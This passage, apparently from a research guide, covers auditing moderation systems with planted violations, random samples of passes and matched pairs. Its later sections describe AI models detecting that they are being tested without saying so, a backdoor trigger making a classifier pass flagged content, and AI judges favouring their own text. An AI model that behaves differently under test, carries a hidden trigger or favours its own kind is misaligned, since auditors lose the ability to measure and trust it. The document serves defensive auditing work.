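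Harlan Mills, an American software engineer, used planted errors to estimate how many real errors a program contained. His formula works for any kind of violation:

Estimated real violations = real violations caught × seeds planted / seeds caught

Enforcer A caught 5,700 real violations and, in this test, 57 of 100 seeds. The formula gives 5,700 × 100 / 57, or 10,000 real violations, of which A missed 4,300. This is capture-recapture with seeds in place of marked fish. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a set of Simon Fraser University course notes, gives a software example in which testers find 73 of 100 errors planted in a program, along with 219 real ones. The program therefore started with about 300 real errors, of which about 81 remain.

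The estimate of the total is as uncertain as the catch rate. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, showed how to calculate correct confidence limits for Mills's method. For enforcer A, dividing 5,700 by each end of the interval for the catch rate gives a total between about 8,500 and 12,200, so A missed between about 2,800 and 6,500 violations.

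The count of real violations caught should include only correct flags. If the auditor used all 6,000 of A's flags, 300 of them wrongful, she would estimate about 10,500 violations. She also has to leave out the seeds that A caught, which are easy to include by mistake.

### Seeds that are too easy or too hard

Every figure so far depends on the assumption that the enforcer catches planted violations at the same rate as real ones. This is hard to arrange because people tend to invent obvious violations.

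In the earlier example, 6,000 of the 10,000 real violations contain well-known slurs, and enforcer A catches 93% of them. The other 4,000 use coded phrases, and A catches 2.5% of them. The table shows the expected results for different sets of 100 seeds.

| Seeds with slurs | Seeds with coded phrases | Seeds caught | Estimated violations | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 93 | 6,100 | 400 |
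| 80 | 20 | 75 | 7,600 | 1,900 |
| 60 | 40 | 57 | 10,000 | 4,300 |
| 0 | 100 | 2.5 | 228,000 | 222,300 |

If the auditor planted only slurs, she would report a recall of 93% and overlook nine-tenths of the misses. Planting only coded phrases would lead her to estimate nearly 23 times as many violations as there are. More seeds of the same kind would not correct either figure.

The right mix is 60 to 40, but the auditor can't learn that from A's confirmed flags, which contain hardly any coded phrases. If she copied the mix in those flags, she would estimate recall at about 92%. She could learn how common coded phrases are among the misses by checking a random sample of passes, but she could then also estimate recall from that sample without any seeds.

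She can still use unrepresentative seeds to measure the catch rate for one defined kind of violation. If she knows her seeds are easier to catch than real violations, she can also treat their catch rate as an upper limit on recall, apart from sampling error. For example, an enforcer that catches only 20% of plain insults is unlikely to do better overall when many real insults are disguised.

### Test advertisements

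Groups outside a platform can plant violations by submitting advertisements, because the platform tells the advertiser whether it has approved each one. Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026) describes a test of Facebook in the months before Brazil's October presidential election. Amnesty wrote 15 ads in Portuguese after studying what people were saying about the election on Facebook and X. Fourteen contained falsehoods, such as wrong instructions for voting, that Amnesty judged to break Meta's rules, and one was neutral.

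Facebook approved eight of the 14 false ads. It rejected the other six only because they seemed to concern politics and the advertiser had not confirmed its identity, and it rejected the neutral ad for the same reason. Without the neutral ad, a reader might have taken the six rejections as evidence that Facebook had detected the falsehoods. Facebook's catch rate for false content could be anywhere from zero to 43% (six of 14). To narrow that range, Amnesty would have to repeat the test from a verified account.

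Amnesty also suggests that Facebook was better at recognising attacks on political opponents, since it stopped five of seven such ads but only one of four that called for military rule. Those numbers are too small to support the comparison, and Facebook's notices never gave an ad's content as the reason for stopping it.

The campaign group Global Witness has run many similar tests. Its *Irish government must hold Big Tech to account* (2023) describes ten ads with violent hate speech, some based on real cases that LGBTQ+ groups had reported. For *Facebook and TikTok fail to block deceptive ads*, it worked with New York University researchers before the 2022 US elections. Its *TikTok performed worst in new test of social media platforms’ ability* covers ads aimed at Ireland in 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported on a test before that year's US presidential election. The consumer organisation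 Ekō ran a test in Germany in 2025, according to heise online's *Before the election*.

| Test | Content | Ads submitted to each platform | Ads approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | Election falsehoods | 20 | TikTok 90%, YouTube none |
| Ireland, 2023 | Hate speech | 10 | TikTok 10, YouTube 10, Facebook 8 |
| South Africa, 2023 | Hate speech | 40 | Meta 40, TikTok 40, YouTube 40, X 38 |
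| Ireland, 2024 | Election falsehoods | 16 | TikTok 16, YouTube 2, X none |
| United States, 2024 | Election falsehoods | 8 | TikTok 4 |
| Germany, 2025 | Hate speech | 10 | Meta 5 |
| Brazil, 2026 | Election falsehoods | 14 | Facebook 8 |

The South African results are the strongest evidence of failure. Global Witness says that none of those ads was coded or hard to interpret, and that some called for a group of people to be killed. YouTube approved all 40, though it restricted 21 of them to certain audiences. When a platform approves every obvious violation in a test, its review of such ads is clearly failing at that time, even if the testers submitted only a few.

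A platform's catch rate in one country is weak evidence of its catch rate in another. YouTube rejected every ad in the 2022 American test, but Global Witness reports that the platform approved every ad in tests before elections in Brazil that year and in India in 2024. X approved 38 of 40 ads in South Africa and none of 16 in Ireland a year later. A platform may enforce its rules more strictly in some countries, as Global Witness suspects, but the ads also differed, and X's two tests concerned different rules.

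Folha de Pernambuco's *ONG alerta Meta sobre falha em detectar anúncios com desinformação no Facebook* reports that Meta called Amnesty's sample "very small". Fortune (2022) reports that Facebook made the same objection to Global Witness that year and added that such tests are not representative of the political ads it reviews every day. The small number of ads does make the estimates imprecise. In Ekō's test, the catch rate of five in ten has a confidence interval from 19% to 81%. The testers also wrote the ads to make a point, so the results can't provide an estimate of recall for all ads.

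Even the confidence intervals may be too narrow, because they assume that the platform judged each ad separately. TikTok told Global Witness that its systems had identified all 16 Irish ads as violations and that a moderator then approved them by mistake. If one person made one mistake about the whole batch, the 16 approvals represent a single human error and no misses by the AI system. Global Witness tested the whole review process and can't tell from outside which part failed.

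Most of these groups also withdrew their ads before anyone could see them, so they did not test later checks. Meta says it reviews ads before and after they appear, according to Metrotoday's *Brasile, otto spot falsi superano i filtri*. TikTok said the four ads it approved in 2024 had passed only the first stage of moderation and never ran. An approval therefore shows that the first review missed a violation, but not that the ad would have stayed up.

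Test results can also depend on the advertiser's account. A Reuters reporter who bought scam ads as a test found that Meta's systems often shut down flagged ads at once, but that advertisers who worked through its official partner agencies could get a human review first (Taipei Times, 2025). A test from a new account may therefore not show how a platform treats established advertisers.

### Covert tests at airports

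Governments have tested airport screening in much the same way. In the United States, undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security pose as passengers and try to carry imitation weapons or explosives past the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). According to officials who spoke to ABC News in 2015, screeners failed 67 of 70 such tests. Their catch rate was about 4% (confidence interval 1% to 12%).

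In one of the tests, an undercover agent set off an alarm, but the screener who then searched him by hand missed the fake explosive taped to his back and let him through. The Washington Times (2015) reported that, after tests at eight airports, the department's inspector general blamed technology, human error and the TSA's procedures. He also told Congress that the TSA's own covert tests had produced similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. That makes it less likely that the inspectors' tests were unusually hard.

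The inspectors ran another round in 2017. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quotes a source who, when asked whether screeners had failed 80% of the time, said this was "in the ballpark". In its official summary, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2017) says only that the tests identified vulnerabilities, because the detailed results are secret.

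The two rounds of tests may not have been equally hard. Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests* cites a source who said the testers in 2017 were secretaries and administrative workers. If the earlier testers had more training, the failure rate could have fallen even if screening had not improved.

The tests also can't show what share of real attackers would get through, since that depends on what attackers bring and how they hide it. In *Aviation Security*, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined whether the TSA based its covert tests on the most serious risks, and concluded that it should run more tests that were. The results would then concern the attacks that matter most, though the tests still wouldn't be a random sample of real attacks.

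### When the enforcer recognises a test

Seeds also give a false result if the enforcer treats them differently because they are tests. Suppose an enforcer recognises half of the seeds as tests and flags all of those, but flags only 57% of the other seeds. It will catch about 78 of 100 seeds while missing 43% of real violations. This can happen even if the seeds are exactly as hard to catch as real violations.

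The best-known precedent is Volkswagen. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software ran the emissions controls in full during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the discrepancy when they measured emissions during ordinary driving.

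A test can also mislead when people anticipate it. Meta noticed that Japanese regulators were searching its public ad library as a "simple test" of how well it dealt with scams, according to internal documents that Reuters obtained and Carrier Management (2025) reported on. Staff identified the most common search terms and ran them repeatedly, deleting ads that looked fraudulent. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* reports that staff removed these ads from Meta's platforms as well as from the library. This removed some scams, but the regulators' searches would have suggested more progress than Meta had made overall. Meta denies that it meant to mislead anyone. Its spokesperson said that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platform, and that user reports of scams had fallen by half, according to Identity Week.

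Recent AI models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether records of chats and coding sessions came from tests. The models ranked a random test record as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time.

Those models answered a direct question, so the experiment does not show that they would have noticed the tests unprompted or behaved differently. It also did not involve enforcers. There is no obvious reason for a simple classifier trained only to score posts for hate speech to treat a test differently, although it may do so if engineers have trained it on earlier seeds. The objection is more serious for an enforcer built on a general-purpose language model, particularly if it can see who submitted an item and what happened before.

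If a language model writes out its reasoning, an auditor could search it for remarks about being tested, but finding none would prove little. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute for two versions of the model Claude. When asked afterwards, the newer version identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for the older one, but it mentioned them unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer monitoring such remarks in both tests and real use, and also warns that their absence is not evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

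### Making seeds resemble real cases

An auditor can reduce the problems of difficulty and recognition by building seeds from past violations. The best source is a random sample of all items, because it contains caught and missed violations in their true proportions. Confirmed flags include only violations that the enforcer caught, and user reports of misses include only those it passed.

If the enforcer has not changed, she will learn little from exact copies of past cases, because it will probably give the same verdicts again. She can instead change details such as names, dates and wording, while keeping whatever made each case hard to catch. Someone then needs to confirm that the altered version still breaks the rule.

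She should next check whether an independent judge, either a person or an unrelated AI model, can tell the seeds from real violations. She could mix 100 seeds with 100 real violations and ask the judge to identify the seeds. A judge who guesses will usually get between 86 and 114 of the 200 right. If the judge gets 140 right, the seeds stand out and she should rewrite them. The comparison items have to be real violations, because the judge could pick out seeds from ordinary items just by noticing that they break a rule.

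An auditor who uses an AI judge should ask it several questions, because the wording of a question can change the answer completely. Li and colleagues found that, on two sets of test tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never identified the tests when asked about the motive behind the interaction, but did so more than 89% of the time when asked about its origin. They also found that the judges' answers depended partly on which company's model had written the material. If an AI model writes the seeds and people wrote the real violations, the judge may detect the difference in style, and so may the enforcer.

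The enforcer may recognise the seeds even if a judge fails to find them. The judge should at least see everything that the enforcer sees, including the account, the time of submission and any attached files. Even if the text is realistic, the enforcer could recognise the seeds if every one comes from an account created that morning.

### Retiring seeds without losing the canaries

Planted violations become less useful once people know about them. In August 2022, Facebook approved all of Global Witness's false ads about the Brazilian election. Global Witness published this result and resubmitted the same ads the next month. It reported that Facebook then approved half of them. Facebook may have become better at detecting election falsehoods, or it may have learned to stop only those particular ads. Global Witness could have checked by submitting new ads of the same kind alongside the old ones.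 If Facebook had stopped half of the old ads and none of the new ones, the improvement would probably have been limited to the old ads.

An organisation should therefore retire a seed after using it to measure the catch rate. But canaries have to stay the same so that small changes in the enforcer can be detected. If an organisation plants 100 new seeds each month, the measured catch rate could easily move by up to 14 percentage points by chance, even when the enforcer hasn't changed. With the same 100 canaries, an unchanged enforcer will give the same verdicts every time, apart from any randomness in the model, so even a few new misses are a warning that it may have changed.

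The organisation can keep a fixed set of planted violations, called canaries, to detect changes in the enforcer, and plant fresh violations to estimate recall. A fall in the catch rate on the canaries can reliably show that the enforcer has become worse, but a rise is poor evidence of improvement because the enforcer may only have learned to recognise them.

### Drawing the sample after the verdicts

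An auditor can avoid the recognition problem by drawing a random sample of real decisions after the enforcer has given its verdicts. Suppose enforcer A judges its million items in March, and the organisation stores every verdict with a copy of the item. In April, the auditor picks 10,000 of the 994,000 passes at random. However good the enforcer is at recognising tests, it could not have recognised those 10,000 items as a test in March, because nobody had chosen them yet.

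If being audited makes an enforcer stricter in general, that would not bias the result, because the enforcer would also catch more real violations. The Japanese regulators could have used the same principle if they had been able to draw ads at random from everything Meta showed in Japan. Meta could then have improved the result only by reducing scams across all of those ads.

The method has a few conditions:

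- Nobody may alter the stored verdicts or delete items before the draw. The people who run the enforcer should not be able to edit the records.
- Someone independent should choose the random numbers, and the people who run the enforcer should not learn them in advance.
- The audit should cover the whole year. If everyone knows that the auditor always samples March, staff can take extra care in March.

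A random sample can also show whether seeds measure recall accurately. Suppose enforcer A catches 90 of 100 seeds, for an interval from 82% to 95%, while the random sample puts its recall between 50% and 65%. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain that gap. The seeds may be too easy, or the enforcer may recognise them, and the auditor would need further tests to find out which. In the meantime, she should report the figure from the random sample. The Volkswagen researchers made a similar comparison between laboratory results and measurements on the road.

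If the two figures agree, the organisation has some reason to rely on seeds between random samples, which take far more work. It should repeat the comparison from time to time, because real violations change and old seeds may no longer resemble them. The comparison is impossible for violations as rare as bombs in luggage, so airport authorities have to judge in some other way how realistic their tests are.

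### Harm, legal limits and leaks into training data

If the enforcer misses a planted violation, real people may see it. Outside groups have avoided this by using ads, which platforms review before publication. Amnesty scheduled its ads for a future date so that it could cancel them. Cybersecurity for Democracy, the New York University team that worked with Global Witness, deleted each ad once it had the platform's decision, according to its *Summary of findings*. The university's ethics board reviewed the team's plans and decided that they did not count as research on human subjects.

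An organisation that runs its own enforcer can block a seed from publication whatever the enforcer decides, but its moderators may still have to read extra hate speech. A planted payment could lead a bank to freeze an account or report a customer to the authorities, and a planted security flaw could end up in a finished product. Someone therefore needs to keep a list of the seeds, stop any action they trigger and remove each one afterwards.

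Auditors cannot plant some kinds of material. Possessing images of child sexual abuse, for example, is a crime in many countries, and an auditor's good intentions may be no defence. Researchers can instead look for material that is already there. *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Tech Transparency Project, a non-profit group, found more than 300 ads with suspected AI-generated child abuse material that Meta had run on Facebook and Instagram in 2026. The ads had reached more than 29,000 people. Meta had removed about half of them by 1 September and took down the rest after it learned of them. Like user reports, such a search gives a minimum number of misses but not the catch rate, because nobody knows how many such ads the group failed to find or how many Meta stopped before they ran.

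Seeds can also get into the enforcer's training data. When the enforcer flags a seed, a reviewer who doesn't know it is a test confirms the flag, and the verdict is added to the retraining data. The retrained enforcer may then catch nearly all the old seeds while its recall on real violations stays at 57%. To prevent this, engineers have to remove the seeds, and any close copies, from the data before each round of training.

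They can do this only for data they control. If the enforcer uses another company's language model, a published set of test cases may already be in that model's training data. Publishing the cases lets others check that each one breaks the rules, which matters when a campaign group accuses a platform of failure. An auditor could publish the cases she has retired and keep private the ones she still intends to use.

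## How can an audit find an enforcer that is lenient only toward some?

An enforcer can treat most people normally and let a few break the rules freely. Suppose enforcer A favours a fifth of the authors, who post a fifth of the million items and commit 2,000 of the 10,000 violations. A flags none of their posts but still catches 57% of everyone else's violations.

| | Favoured authors | Other authors | All authors |
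|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 200,000 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Violations | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct flags | 0 | 4,560 | 4,560 |
| Wrongful flags | 0 | 240 | 240 |
| Misses | 2,000 | 3,440 | 5,440 |
| Precision | no flags to check | 95% | 95% |
| Recall | 0% | 57% | 45.6% |
| False omission rate | 1.0% | 0.43% | 0.55% |

A reviewer who checks the flags still finds that 95% are right, because she never sees the favoured authors' posts. If she also read 10,000 randomly chosen posts that the enforcer had passed, she would find about 55 misses and estimate recall at between 39% and 53%. That is lower than before, but an enforcer that was slightly worse at everything would produce a similar estimate.

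Selective leniency means that an enforcer misses a much larger share of violations for some authors, beneficiaries, topics or situations than for others. It can be accidental, chosen by the operator or the result of sabotage.

### Poor coverage of a language or topic

The most common cause is a lack of training data or moderators for some languages. Tonneau and colleagues simulated Twitter and found that the moderators the company reported having could have meaningfully reduced engagement with hateful tweets in English, French and German, but would have left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese "effectively unmoderated". A large reduction in German would have taken about 1,000 moderators. A similar reduction in Arabic would have taken at least ten times as many, partly because the classifiers were worse at Arabic.

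It is harder to tell whether Twitter was more lenient in some languages. After five months, 15 of the 58 hateful English tweets in the random sample were gone (26%), but only 3 of the 32 Portuguese ones (9%). The differences between languages were not statistically significant. Annotators had read 30,000 random tweets in each language but found only 32 to 181 hateful ones per language. The researchers calculated that with so few, they could reliably detect a language's difference from English only if it was at least about 18 to 26 percentage points. Twitter could therefore have been much more lenient in Portuguese without the study showing it.

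Recall can vary as much between topics. In the audit of Bluesky, it was 60% for the categories that software handled and zero for those left to people.

Platforms rarely publish recall, so they could compare groups more easily than outsiders can. Outsiders can't use appeals for the comparison either because, as Davy points out, some groups are considerably more willing to appeal than others. User reports probably have the same problem.

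### Exemptions for important users

Operators sometimes choose to be lenient toward some users. Meta's cross-check programme gives extra review to posts by listed users, including politicians, celebrities and business partners. In *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), Meta says it built the programme to prevent wrongful removals, which are a real problem at its scale. The company told the Oversight Board, the body it set up to review its moderation, that it made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. At that volume, 99% accuracy would still mean a million mistakes a day.

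When Meta's systems identify a violation by an ordinary user, Meta usually removes the post at once. A listed user's post stays up until people have reviewed it, which took more than five days on average when the Board published its opinion in December 2022. Those reviewers could also apply exceptions and consider context, which reviewers of ordinary users' posts often could not do. The Board concluded that Meta had chosen the protected users largely for business reasons. According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*, disclosures by former employee Frances Haugen showed that the programme covered millions of accounts. It had allowed billions of views of posts that Meta would otherwise have removed.

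Extra review does not by itself show that Meta missed more violations by listed users. Some of the posts it left up may have broken no rule, and it may have been wrong to remove similar posts by ordinary users. The Board could not tell, because Meta gave it no information showing that the company tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than its other decisions. Meta could find out by having reviewers judge random samples of flagged posts from both groups by the same standard, with the authors' names hidden.

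The auditor would have to sample from the original flags, because a sample of removals alone would leave out the listed users' posts that Meta decided to keep. She should also record how long each violation stayed up. A post that Meta removes on the sixth day counts as caught in most recall figures, although most of its audience may already have seen it.

Meta later reduced the delay. The Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* says that the company had cleared the backlog of listed users' posts. Meta resolved 90% of the cases created in the first half of 2023 in 96% less time than in the previous half-year. The programme continues, though Meta renamed the list-based part Secondary Sensitive Entity Review in April 2024.

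### Thresholds that protect advertisers

Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (2025) reports, based on internal documents, that Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Meta charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more for their ads, a practice it called "penalty bids". If the systems' estimates are accurate, at least 95% of bans are right, but many fraudsters may stay in business. Of 1,000 advertisers rated 90% likely to be fraudulent, about 900 would be fraudsters, and Meta would ban none of them.

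A single threshold for everyone is lenient towards uncertain cases, but not towards any chosen group. Reuters also describes more selective practices. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being shut down. All of those strikes could have been correct, so an auditor who measured precision and recall for individual ads might find nothing wrong. Because the leniency was in the penalty, she would need to compare what happened to large and small advertisers after the same number of confirmed violations.

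In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was also not supposed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Such a limit favours big spenders, because banning one large advertiser can use up as much of it as banning many small ones. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed that year had together brought in $67 million a month. Fortune (2025) adds that when enforcement staff proposed shutting down fraudulent accounts, Meta sought assurance that its growth teams would not object "given the revenue impact".

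Meta disputes this account. Its spokesman told Reuters that the documents were selective and that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He said penalty bids were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

The rules themselves can be lenient too. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the company's policies. The rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". An auditor who judged those cases by Meta's written rules would count most of them as correctly allowed. To find this leniency, she would have to judge some items by the rule's purpose and report those results separately.

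### Models that favour text like their own

An enforcer built on a language model may also be lenient towards text that the same model wrote. This matters when one AI system writes code or documents and a related one checks them. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models scored their own summaries above other writers' even when people considered them equally good. The better a model could recognise its own text after further training, the more it favoured that text. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges also favoured models trained on text written by the judge itself or by a closely related model.

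These experiments were mostly about quality, and a model that favours its own style might still flag clear rule violations in its own text. An auditor testing whether an enforcer favours its own text also has to consider that the text may really be better, or that its violations may be harder to spot.

An auditor can separate favouritism from difficulty by having enforcers built on two models each check code written by both. Suppose an enforcer built on model X passes 60% of the violations in X's code and 40% of those in Y's, a gap of 20 percentage points. An enforcer built on Y passes 55% of the violations in X's code and 40% of those in Y's, a gap of 15 points in the same direction. Since both enforcers miss more of the violations in X's code, those violations are probably harder to find. The 5-point difference between the gaps estimates the two models' combined favouritism towards their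 own code, if the difficulty of each writer's code affects both enforcers equally.

The two models may still miss the same violations. If X misunderstands a security rule, it may both write code that breaks the rule and pass that code on review. The result is the same as favouritism, but it can happen without the model recognising its own work.

### Deliberate leniency built into a model

Someone with access to an enforcer's training data could teach it to pass anything that contains a secret signal. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a road sign classifier to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever a particular sticker was attached. It classified ordinary signs well, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. A content enforcer with a similar "backdoor" might pass any post that includes a certain odd phrase.

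In that experiment, people built in the flaw on purpose, and Meta's exemptions were ordinary business decisions. There appears to be no public case of an enforcer in real use that chose, for its own reasons, to protect certain people or other AI systems. An auditor can look for written exemptions in an enforcer's settings, but a backdoor in a trained model leaves no such list, so she has to test the enforcer's behaviour.

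### How many passes it takes to compare two groups

If the auditor suspects that enforcer A favours certain authors, she can draw separate random samples of their passes and other people's, which is a form of stratified sampling. About 1.0% of the favoured authors' passes are violations, against 0.43% for the rest. To distinguish two such rates, p₁ and p₂, she needs about this many reviews from each group:

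n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level, the chance that she would report a difference when there is none, at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance that she would detect a difference of this size, at 80%. She would need to review about 3,500 passes per group, and would expect to find 35 misses among favoured authors' posts and 15 among the others'. At 30 seconds a post, the 7,000 reviews would take nearly 60 hours.

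Partial leniency is harder to detect. If A caught the favoured authors' violations at half the normal rate, 0.72% of their passes would be misses, and the auditor would need about 11,000 reviews per group.

A higher rate of violations among the passes also doesn't prove leniency, because one group may break the rules more often. If the favoured authors had committed 4,650 violations and A had caught 57% of them, about 1.0% of their passes would still be missed violations. The auditor therefore also has to count the correct flags in each group and compare recall. In the running example, A has no correct flags for favoured authors and 4,560 for everyone else.

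Those flag counts can save the auditor a lot of work when the leniency is total. Suppose she notices that A has never flagged anyone in the group. The group's members may all be law-abiding, but if A caught their violations at the usual 57% rate, the chance of it missing all four of any given four violations would be 0.43⁴, or about 3%. Four confirmed violations among the group's passes would therefore be good evidence of leniency, unless they were unusually hard to spot. She would find that many by checking about 400 passes.

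### Searching without a suspect

An auditor who draws a random sample from all passes doesn't have to guess in advance whom the enforcer favours. Of the 55 misses in her sample of 10,000 passes, about 20 would be by the favoured authors. They wrote only a fifth of the passed items, so she would have expected about 11. With a sample of this size she has roughly an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, and she can sort the same misses by language, topic, account age or anything else on record.

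The more attributes she tests, the more false alarms she will get. If she tests 20 unrelated attributes at the 5% level, on average one will look significant even when the enforcer treats everyone alike. She can require stronger evidence for each attribute, or check the first result on a fresh sample. Tonneau and colleagues ran into this problem with account suspensions. In an overall test, they found that the treatment of people who posted hate speech varied between languages, but after correcting for the number of comparisons, they could not say which language was the exception.

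Random sampling also works badly when the favoured group is tiny. If an exemption protects a few authors who commit 20 of the 10,000 violations, a random sample of 10,000 passes has only about an 18% chance of including any of these 20 violations. They could still matter a great deal, for example if they were large fraudulent payments.

### Matched pairs

When the auditor has a particular attribute in mind, she can test its effect with far fewer items by planting the same violation twice. The copies differ only in that attribute, such as the author's name or the company that would benefit. She then looks for pairs in which the enforcer flags one copy and passes the other.

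With 50 pairs, enforcer A would give results like these:

| | Favoured author's copy flagged | Favoured author's copy passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary author's copy flagged | 0 | 28 |
| Ordinary author's copy passed | 0 | 22 |

The 22 pairs in which A passed both copies give no information about favouritism. In the other 28, A's two verdicts differed, always in the same direction. McNemar's test calculates how likely such a lopsided result would be if the author made no difference. Each disagreement would then be like a fair coin toss, so the chance of all 28 falling the same way is 2 × (1/2)²⁸, or about one in 134 million.

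Write b for the number of disagreements in one direction and c for the number in the other. For larger numbers, statisticians use an approximate version of the test:

McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The value here is 28, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The auditor could have used far fewer pairs. Six disagreements in the same direction are enough for significance, and 13 pairs would produce at least six about 86% of the time.

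Real results are usually less clear-cut. If A only halved its catch rate for favoured authors and its verdicts varied at random, 50 pairs might give 20 disagreements in one direction and six in the other. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven just under 1% of the time, so the auditor would still have good evidence of favouritism.

Matched pairs are efficient because every planted item is a violation, so reviewers don't have to read hundreds of innocent posts to find one. The two copies in each pair also differ only in the attribute, so the auditor doesn't need to worry that one group's violations are more subtle. Fifty pairs require 100 planted items, while comparing random samples requires 7,000 reviews.

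The auditor has to take some care with the design:

- She should submit the two copies some time apart and vary which goes first, because the enforcer may treat the second as spam.
- She should include some pairs with no difference at all. If the enforcer often gives different verdicts on identical copies, she will know how much of the disagreement is noise.
- She should change nothing else by accident. If every favoured copy comes from a ten-year-old account and every ordinary copy from a new one, she may be measuring the effect of account age.

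An auditor can't usually post from a politician's real account, but an organisation that runs its own enforcer can change the author's details on stored items and submit them to a copy of the enforcer. The copy needs the same lists and thresholds as the live system, or the test will miss exemptions that operate outside the model. The test will also fail if the enforcer detects that both versions of an item are tests and treats both strictly.

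A pair test can show that an attribute changes the verdict, but the size of the effect may be different for real violations. If the planted violations are so subtle that the enforcer misses nearly all of them, its verdicts on the paired copies will match even when it is lenient towards one group.

The greatest limitation is that the auditor has to guess what to vary. If she varies authors' names but the enforcer is lenient toward a topic, it may treat both items the same way in all 50 pairs. Matching results clear the enforcer only of the bias she tested. She can get ideas for what to vary from lists of exemptions, commercial interests such as advertisers' spending, or violations the enforcer missed in a random sample.

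A random sample can also show whose violations A misses most, and a pair test can help show why. Suppose the sample shows that A misses unusually many violations by one group of people, who mostly write in coded phrases. If A gives identical posts the same verdict whoever appears to have written them, it is probably missing the violations because of the phrases rather than who wrote them.

### Lenient auditors in Gujarat

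The people who check an enforcer may be lenient too, especially if they depend on the organisation they are checking. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best experimental evidence, from 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The law required each plant to hire and pay a private firm to measure its pollution three times a year and report to the regulator, so an auditor known for leniency could expect more business.

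The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a reformed system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants under the old system reported paying 24,000 on average, often less than proper measurements would cost.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "backchecks" but not when they would happen.
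- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also arranged unannounced backchecks at some of the plants under the old system. The old system's auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for one pollutant, particulate matter (the fine dust in smoke), and 73% of their readings were in a narrow band just below the limit. Only 19% of the backcheck readings were in that band, and 59% were over the limit. The auditors had apparently made up figures that would pass without attracting attention.

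The engineers could discover this because they repeated readings regardless of what the auditor had reported. If they had checked only the plants that auditors reported as over the limit, they would have checked 7% of the particulate readings and learned almost nothing about the false passes.

Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance. The reforms reduced that by about 80%. Better auditing firms joining the new system can't explain the improvement, because some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance under the reformed one. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system placed 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, but only 14% of backcheck readings fell there.

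About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The 0.21 figure depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme ones reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to believe that those readings were genuine.

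The experiment can't show how much each reform contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. The accuracy bonus has the best separate evidence. Reported pollution in the reformed group fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while reports under the old system stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus caused the jump, provided nothing else changed for the reformed group at the same time.

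The evidence for backchecks is more tentative. Under the old system, audit firms reported more accurately when one of their clients had recently had a backcheck, perhaps because they realised another could follow. There is no separate evidence for random assignment or central payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other, since backchecks alone would leave an auditor with a reason to please the plant that might rehire it. Higher pay alone could easily fail because a plant could still offer the auditor money on the side.

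A company that chooses and pays the auditor of its own enforcer creates much the same incentive as the old system in Gujarat. The experiment covered only factories in one state, so its effects may not be the same size in AI audits. But a company could copy its design by having someone else choose the auditor and having a second team recheck a random sample of the auditor's verdicts, including those that agree with the enforcer's decision to pass something.

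## How do tax authorities, banks and law firms measure what they miss?

The engineers in Gujarat exposed false reports by repeating randomly chosen readings, whatever the auditor had reported. Tax authorities, banks and law firms also look for what they have missed. In the United States, the tax authority audits some taxpayers at random, banks review transactions just below the level that triggers an alert, and lawyers sample the documents their software has excluded.

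### Random tax audits

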